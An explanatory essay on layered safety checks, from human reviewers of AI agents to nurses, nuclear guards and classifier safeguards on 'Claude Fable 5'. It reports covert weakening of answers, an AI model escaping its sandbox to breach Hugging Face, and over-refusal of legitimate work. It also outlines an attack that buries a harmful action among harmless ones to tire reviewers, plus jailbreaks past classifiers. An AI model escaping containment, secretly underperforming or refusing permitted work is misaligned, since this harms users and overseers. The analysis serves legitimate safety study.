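Sending more actions to a person may make approval less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer who gets worse as the work accumulates. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

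*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

*C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches all dangers for the first 25 reviews, 60% after 45, and 20% after 65 or more.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that an AI guard had scored for risk. The guard allowed actions with low scores and sent the rest to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to send 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through. The extra reviews caught some dangerous actions that the guard would have allowed, but they also tired the reviewer, who then missed more of the other dangerous ones.

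This result comes from a simulation, not from a study of real people, and its pattern follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed. If the reviewer could check all 125 actions without tiring, sending every action for review would be safest. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

The model also suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When a guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions add 44 reviews, and the simulated reviewer then approves the harmful action about 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% adds 13 reviews, which is too few to tire the reviewer. An attacker can overcome this by adding more harmless actions, but needs about twice as many before the reviewer begins to tire.

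### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Yan published the main hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

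One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically, but all seven that went too far fell within them.

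| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model, then user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave people less protection, although they might have been expected to give more. After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions than the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from the AI-model group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

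The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules accounted for only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action without stopping anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose it.

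Fatigue is a poor explanation for this result, because people who wrote rules answered fewer prompts than those who approved every action. The rule writers may have felt protected by their rules, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

The rules were very broad, participants took only about 11 minutes on average to finish the whole study, including its questionnaires, and no real money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Exceeding the task is not always harmful, since some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance the assistant offered to buy.

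### Making approval more useful

Fewer prompts would leave people more time to read each one. Suppose a filter sends a person only the riskiest tenth of actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. If the lighter load raises the person's catch rate from 5% to 17%, the two rates measured in Anthropic's test, the person stops about 15% of all dangerous actions instead of 5%. Because about 85% would still get through, the remaining prompts also need to be clearer. For example, they could state which files a command will delete, who owns them and whether anyone can restore them.

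In *plan-level review*, a person makes one decision about a whole task. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, and a plan is a good place to state the limits that were missing in AmPermBench. But the agent may depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

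If users also reviewed the results, they would see such departures. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This works for files, but a user cannot take back a payment or a leaked password, so those actions still need a check beforehand.

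*Planted test errors* are fake dangerous actions that the software mixes in with real prompts, as in Anthropic's experiment. Managers can use them to measure how often a reviewer misses danger, which is otherwise hard because real dangers are rare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors also give reviewers more reason to read each prompt. If 1 real prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and the software adds one fake for every 100 real prompts, a reviewer will find something to refuse about once in 100 prompts.

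However, reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes and still miss real dangers that look different. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that testing reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Varying the fakes and reporting only team results would reduce both problems, but employers could not then tell which reviewer needs a break.

*Limits on access* work even when no one is paying attention. An agent that cannot reach the payment system cannot make a payment. The usual method is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but someone may have to change its settings for each new task, and the agent can still damage whatever is inside. Limits work best where the rule is simple and rarely needs an exception. In AmPermBench, many errors involved other people's files and jobs. If the agent's account could change only what belonged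 to the user, neither a person nor a classifier would have to notice who owned them.

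## How people behave when they know there is another check

Unlike a smoke detector, an inspector may change how carefully they work when a second one is added. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

Besides common-mode failure, Sagan named two ways redundancy could backfire. In *social shirking*, each guard does less because others are also watching. In *overcompensation*, people push the protected activity harder because it seems safer. Shirking weakens the safety layers, whereas overcompensation leaves them unchanged but places more frequent or more severe demands on them. A test of the guards might therefore reveal shirking, but it would not reveal that managers had started storing more dangerous material because the guards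 were there.

### The arithmetic of shirking

Suppose one careful checker catches 90% of errors. Adding a second, equally careful checker whose misses are independent would raise the total to 99%. But if each relaxes and catches only 65%, both miss 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25%, of errors. The pair then catches 87.75%, fewer than one careful checker would catch alone, and the work takes two people's time.

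Two checkers who each catch 80% of errors together catch 96%, which is still more than the roughly 90% that one careful checker catches alone. Mild shirking therefore wastes part of the second person's work, but adding that person does harm only if shirking pushes each checker's rate below about 68%.

People who relax in this way are not necessarily being lazy. If a partner catches 65% of errors, only 35 of every 100 errors that a checker finds would otherwise have got through, so the same care prevents about a third as much harm as it would without the partner. Rarely finding a mistake also discourages the second checker. If 1 dose of medicine in 100 is wrong and the first nurse catches 90% of the mistakes, the second will find a mistake only once in 1,000 doses, and may come to think of the check as a formality.

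### Two people watching a machine

The other check can be a machine. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulation and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events but left out six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, even though those with the aid had been told that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

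*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events that the automated aid failed to announce and obeyed 3.25 of its six false instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals on either measure. If two people had each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, they would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six on average.

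This experiment does not establish that the students were shirking, because the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and may have been too busy to watch the gauges. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand cut the number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

### Double-checking medicines

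Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses almost always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent, while 92.5% were *primed*, meaning that the first nurse had told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose to expect.

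Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The interval was wide partly because nurses skipped or left incomplete only 231 of the required checks, which left few doses for comparison. When checks were optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they have asked for it themselves, but they may also have differed in other ways from nurses who did not ask.

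Interviews and observation in other children's units suggest why required checks become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes primed checks as "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff for independent checks, and often thought them unnecessary for a familiar patient on a familiar drug. One nurse said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

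A randomised simulation tested the effect of an independent second check by having 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepare medicines containing planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately.

| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught by a pair | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
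| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

The last column, which squares the share of errors that a lone nurse missed, is only a benchmark. Pairs can fall short of it without any shirking because some errors are hard for everyone to see, like the inputs that made several programs fail at once. Comparing the same nurses under both conditions gives better evidence of shirking. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They may have counted on their partner to find whatever they missed. For experienced nurses, the second check worked nearly as well as the benchmark predicts.

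Double-checking also helped in an earlier trial. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses with simulated patients. Double-checking raised the detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight rose only from 9% to 33%.

The benefit of double-checking has to be weighed against the time it takes. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines. Westbrook and colleagues timed a double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining the two figures, which come from different hospitals, gives roughly 125 hours of checking for each error prevented. That could be worthwhile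 for chemotherapy, where one mistake can kill, but is hard to justify for a mild painkiller.

### Six nuclear warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads without its crew's knowledge. The missiles under its wings were supposed to be inert. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups should have checked them before take-off:

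- Staff in the weapons storage area did not inspect all of the missiles.
- The crew that towed them to the aircraft did not inspect them either.
- The control centre did not look up their status in its database.
- The B-52's navigator checked only the missiles under the right wing, which really were inert.

The bomber then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before handlers came to unload it, followed the procedure and found the warheads. PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) reports that 36 hours passed before anyone accounted for the weapons.

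If each group independently skipped its check one time in 10, all four would skip together only once in 10,000 times. Social shirking could explain why they all did, since each group knew that others were supposed to look. But *Misplaced Nukes*, in the same magazine, reports that the Air Force's investigator blamed a breakdown in "training, discipline, supervision, and leadership". If everyone at the base had got used to shortcuts, the same lapses would have occurred even if nobody was counting on anyone else. The navigator inspected only one side even though no later check would follow before take-off, but the earlier checks may have been reassuring.

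### Safer cars and riskier driving

The best-known claim about overcompensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1975 he examined the safety equipment that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s, such as seat belts and collapsible steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because protected drivers drove less carefully. He found that more occupants survived, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Economists now call this response to safety measures the *Peltzman effect*.

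The effect of changed behaviour can be expressed as an offset, which is the share of a device's expected benefit that is lost. If a device would cut deaths by 20% with no change in driving, but deaths fall by only 15%, the offset is 25%. Peltzman estimated an offset of about 100%. A safety device does net harm in this way only if the offset is more than 100%.

Most later estimates are much smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984) found signs of riskier driving, but judged that the equipment's protection far outweighed the added risk. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied seat-belt use across the United States and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. However, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions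 or injuries among drivers in Washington State, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

The type of device may explain some of this disagreement. A driver can feel that better brakes stop the car sooner, and can use them to follow other cars more closely. A collapsible steering column feels like any other until there is a crash, so drivers have little reason to respond to it. Even when a device saves a driver's life, the crash can still cause injury, expense and lost time, which limits how much extra risk is worth taking.

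Rodgers (2002) estimated that child-resistant packaging cut aspirin deaths among young children by about a third. This casts doubt on Sagan's claim, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, that childproof caps on aspirin bottles increased poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His claim implies an offset above 100%, meaning that the change in parents' behavior more than cancelled the caps' protection.

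### The second O-ring

Sagan's main case of overcompensation is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas, the second as a backup in case the first did not seal. Both O-rings in one joint failed in the unusual cold that morning.

The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold could slow the first ring's movement into place. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay, but Sagan writes that they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. One later explained that if the engineers were right about the first ring, "the secondary O-ring would seat". Nobody seems to have considered that the cold would stiffen both rings.

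The managers were relying on the second ring as a backup, but NASA had stopped listing the joint as redundant in 1982. Pressure inside the motor could open the joint too far for the second ring to seal.

Sagan offers this account as an alternative to two others. The commission that investigated the accident stressed pressure to keep to the launch schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings as normal, and that its managers were following their rules. Sagan responds to the schedule explanation by pointing out that officials knew cold could affect the O-rings and analysed the danger the night before the launch, following NASA's safety rules. He objects that Vaughan's account does not adequately explain why people kept to the rules that night instead of pressing harder to wait for the warmer weather expected the next afternoon. But the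 three accounts are compatible. Schedule pressure could have made the managers want to launch, past flights could have made damage seem tolerable, and the second ring could have given them a reason to set the warning aside. The testimony is good evidence that they used the backup to justify the launch, but it cannot show that they would have waited if the joint had had only one ring.

### Do extra guards do more harm than good?

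Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards affect one another's performance. He argues that this is a reason to think carefully about how many guards to use, but that adding more could still bring a net benefit.

The effect of adding guards depends on how fast each guard's performance falls. In Sagan's illustration, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

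| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under the subtraction model, whereas under multiplication the sixth guard just makes almost no difference. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, so experienced managers evidently don't expect performance to collapse. This is weak support, since attacks are so rare that managers could be wrong for decades without finding out. Still, it is hard to believe that a guard would stop making any effort because five colleagues are present.

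Bunn also points out that having more guards can improve performance. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also spare people for a two-person rule, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. But a site that expands its force quickly may overwork its guards, cut their training or hire people without proper background checks. Interviews suggested that such problems occurred at some plants after 2001.

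Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. To represent shirking, the simulation lowers each guard's effectiveness to 70% when there are 20% more guards than necessary, and to 55% when there are at least twice as many as necessary. If ten fully effective guards are enough, twelve do the work of only 8.4. The managers respond by hiring more, and security returns to the desired level with about 18. Shirking by itself therefore wastes money in this model but does not leave the site less secure in the end. That result depends on managers being able to afford more guards, and on the assumption that effectiveness never falls below 55%.

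Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulation supports two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode failure, in which attackers get themselves hired as guards, made security worse. Shirking aggravated this, because replacing the lost effort meant hiring more people, which let in more infiltrators. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, partly because the simulated managers also cut back risky work when they felt unsafe. But they expanded that work whenever they felt secure, which used up the spare protection until even weak attackers became a threat. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real guards.

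### Keeping a second check real

In *blind checking*, the second person does not see the first one's answer. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and compare it with the prepared medicine before discussing the result. For a calculated dose, each nurse could write down a figure before seeing the other's. This keeps one nurse from passing a mistake to the other, but it does not ensure that both try hard. In the simulation with 82 nurses, the less experienced ones did worse in pairs even though the checks were separate.

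*Named responsibility* may make checkers try harder, but a signature alone is a weak form of it, since nurses already sign for checks they have barely made. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling airline pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their errors with automated systems. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Earlier laboratory work by Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) is more encouraging. People asked to shout as loudly as they could stopped holding back in groups when they believed that someone could measure each person's noise. A hospital could do something similar by recording what each checker found before the two compare results, so that a miss can be traced to one person.

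*Planted errors* make such records informative. If a supervisor plants 40 errors over several months, a nurse who catches 90% of errors will find about 36 and one who catches 65% will find about 26, a difference that chance would rarely produce. These tests have to look like ordinary work. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks with equipment like that used in laser tag, but Bunn notes that the guards know when a test is under way, so the exercise measures how well they fight when alert and could miss shirking on an ordinary night. On a hospital ward, someone must also be ready to stop every planted error before it reaches a patient, so a pharmacy or a training room is a safer place to begin.

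Overcompensation needs a different remedy, because even a perfectly careful second checker cannot prevent managers from taking more risk. Managers can decide in advance what the backup is for. If a rule forbids launching when the first seal is in doubt, they can no longer cite the second seal as a reason to launch. Managers who want to use a backup to justify faster or riskier work should first have to show that it would still function under the conditions that threaten the main layer.

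## Safeguards that block legitimate work

A safety layer can work as designed and still do harm if it stops someone who should get through. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit for a few minutes. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, kept the cockpit door locked and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain buzzed, knocked and finally tried to break the door down, but it held. After about ten minutes the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died.

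Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. In case a pilot passed out while alone, crew members could open the door from outside with an emergency code. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could refuse entry with a switch that disabled the keypad for several minutes. This gave the final decision to whoever was inside, on the assumption that the danger was outside. The switch would keep out a captain trying to save the aircraft as well as a hijacker trying to seize it, even if the captain knew the code.

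French investigators did not recommend changing the locks. European regulators instead advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, adopted this practice but dropped it in 2017, partly because the changeovers kept the door open longer.

### When help and harm need the same answer

An AI classifier that judges only the text of a request can block legitimate work, because people with opposite aims can send the same text. A security engineer and a thief might both ask for the flaws in a program, one to fix them and the other to exploit them. Changing the threshold or making the classifier more accurate can't separate identical requests. That requires information from outside the request, such as who is asking, and an attacker may lie about that.

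Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical work that a classifier would block if it blocked all work on dangerous germs and poisons. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

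As AI models gain new abilities, safeguards can block new kinds of legitimate work. Anthropic tested how well its models predict whether a genetic change will let a harmless virus assemble its outer shell. Doctors use such viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, but the ability to make these predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

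Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but it has stronger safeguards. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*, and reported then that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

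Many of the requests that trigger a fallback are probably harmless, and Anthropic knows this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale of requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful. The classifier blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a neighboring band of probably benign ones that the company calls the *safety margin*. The margin has the same effect as a low threshold on a smoke detector. It also helps against *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request to trick a safeguard. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches the margin, where the answers are unlikely to help an attacker.

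Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, it blocked almost everything.

The margin soon contributed to a false alarm about the safeguards. Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone until 1 July.

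Anthropic said the prompts had bypassed only the blocks on borderline requests, which were there as a precaution. Every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although others could repeat the comparison. If the company is right, outsiders mistook a harmless gap in the outermost part of the safeguards for a failure of the whole, and all users lost access for nearly three weeks as a result.

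Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic itself thought the gap the technique used exposed nothing dangerous, but the classifier that closed it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### How the safeguards changed

Anthropic relaxed other safeguards over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported |
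|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

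For the August update, the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, added detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology then triggered far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

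Blocked requests can fall because the classifier improves or because the developer decides to allow more, and allowing more may let more dangerous requests through. The September figure reflects both causes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the improvement to a new policy that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic reports that the August classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm, but its announcement gives no miss rate alongside the 85% figure.

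*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the latest version, Fable 5.2, blocks less than its predecessors, though Anthropic considers its safeguards equally strong. But in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers version 5.2, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks and does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development.

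The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user did not write can trigger a block. This is a sensible precaution against hidden instructions, but an attacker could exploit it by putting alarming text in a malicious file so that a defender's AI system refuses to examine it.

### What the blocks cost

Fable 5's benchmark scores show how much the harm from a block depends on what happens next. The AI newsletter The Batch collected results from several testing organisations in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When the testers counted each block as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. On the same testers' overall index of economically useful tasks, counting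 blocks as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Switching to Opus 4.8 when safeguards interrupted Fable 5 almost eliminated the performance loss on exam questions, which Opus 4.8 can usually answer. It helped less on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, but only 17.6% of the tasks passed when Opus 4.8 took over. The interrupted tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the difference.

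Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's own comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about a twelfth.

Refusals can do more damage in an emergency, when a defender has no time to find another tool. In *The safety penalty*, a post for the security group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) describes how an OpenAI model that the company was testing without its usual guardrails escaped its isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked their usual commercial model to help investigate, it refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, which they could run themselves. Bianco writes that this delayed the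 response but does not say how long the delay was or which model refused. Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running other models, so a typical company might have lost more time.

Kelly, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, quotes a warning from OpenAI that safeguards on its Astra model may also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. For customers who reach Astra through their own software, a paused task ends. This is worse than a refusal at the start, because the agent may already have changed half of the files it was meant to change.

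### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model refuses a harmless request. An early test, *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 prompts that a model should refuse, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

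*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) is much larger because AI models wrote it. One model turned harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and other models checked the results. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 that are harmful. Among the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The developers had therefore mostly chosen different thresholds for refusing, and few had built a model that was better at telling the two apart.

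By 2025, separate classifiers could do much better on narrow subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But these classifiers covered only a short list of weapons-related questions. Anthropic decided that a model as capable as Fable 5 needed a broader ban, and most of the model's false positives in biology came from that breadth rather than from errors in applying the ban.

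*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test of the early classifiers, shows how broad that ban was. The tester gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
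| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the true rate for high-school biology could have been below 80%, and the August update has since changed it. Still, the result shows how a safeguard could make the model useless to a biology teacher yet affect fewer than 5% of sessions, since most users never asked about biology.

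None of these tests settles what to do about dual-use requests. Anyone who understands the question about a Python process can correctly label it safe, but a request to find the weak points in a web server has no single correct label because the right response depends on who owns the server.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests of this second kind, using 2,390 examples from an American student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests that contained words associated with attacks 2.7 times as often as similar requests in neutral language. They refused 44% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34% of requests to analyse malicious software. Models also refused more often when users said they had permission.

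This seems to conflict with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a sentence stating what an agent could change made permission checkers far more accurate. But those checkers were designed to keep the agent within the user's wishes, so the sentence was a reasonable thing to rely on. A misuse classifier is designed to protect against the user, and an attacker can claim permission as easily as a defender.

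### Weakened help without notice

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, described in its system card, a 319-page safety document that Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. When users asked for help developing advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable 5 would give them worse answers without telling them. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping rivals speed up AI development, and expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

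The policy drew severe criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that it would hinder people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Alignment researchers also had reason for concern, because they often train models to study how bad behaviour develops and may need the same tools as a competitor.

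Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated aims, and the hidden safeguard as the damaging part. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the launch, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback, which its system card now describes.

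An open refusal delays users, but they know to look for help elsewhere. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may use it. Suppose an engineer asks for code to test a new training method, gets a poor version, and finds that the method doesn't work. The engineer may abandon a good idea and tell colleagues that it failed.

Hidden safeguards also make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to improve its classifiers, but users cannot report a block they never noticed. Few people would have received weakened answers, but nobody could have told whether theirs had been weakened. A researcher whose code failed would have had to consider sabotage as well as ordinary error, which would have made every answer in the field less useful. A hidden false positive resembles the stuck gauge at Buncefield, which showed a normal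 reading after it had stopped measuring.

Secretly weakening an answer, rather than openly refusing, avoids prompting attackers to try another wording, and may waste their time. This advantage is greatest when nearly everyone who triggers the safeguard is an attacker. It was weak here, because many people who build language models are doing nothing that Anthropic would want to stop.

### The developer's case for blocking broadly

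Anthropic defends its visible safeguards mainly on the grounds that a false positive annoys someone, whereas a miss could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Suppose that a wrongly blocked request costs the user $1 on average, because the weaker model's answer is slightly worse, and that answering a harmful request adds $10 million to the expected damage. By the cost rule given earlier, blocking a type of request is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 10 million requests of that type is harmful, even though nearly all of the people blocked would be innocent.

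The fallback strengthens this case. If users got no answer at all and each false positive cost them $20, more than 1 in 500,000 requests would have to be harmful.

The weak point of the argument is its figure for damage, which should count only what the answer adds to what an attacker could do without it. If another model would give the same answer, as with the exploit code in the Amazon report, blocking it prevents almost no damage and isn't worth even $1. Anthropic's case is therefore stronger for biology, where its tests indicate that Fable 5 could provide help an attacker could not find elsewhere, than for vulnerabilities that many models can already find.

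Anthropic also argues that broad blocking let it release Fable 5 sooner, and estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Compared with waiting, the broad block left almost nobody worse off at first, because programmers and lawyers could use the new model and biologists could still use the older one.

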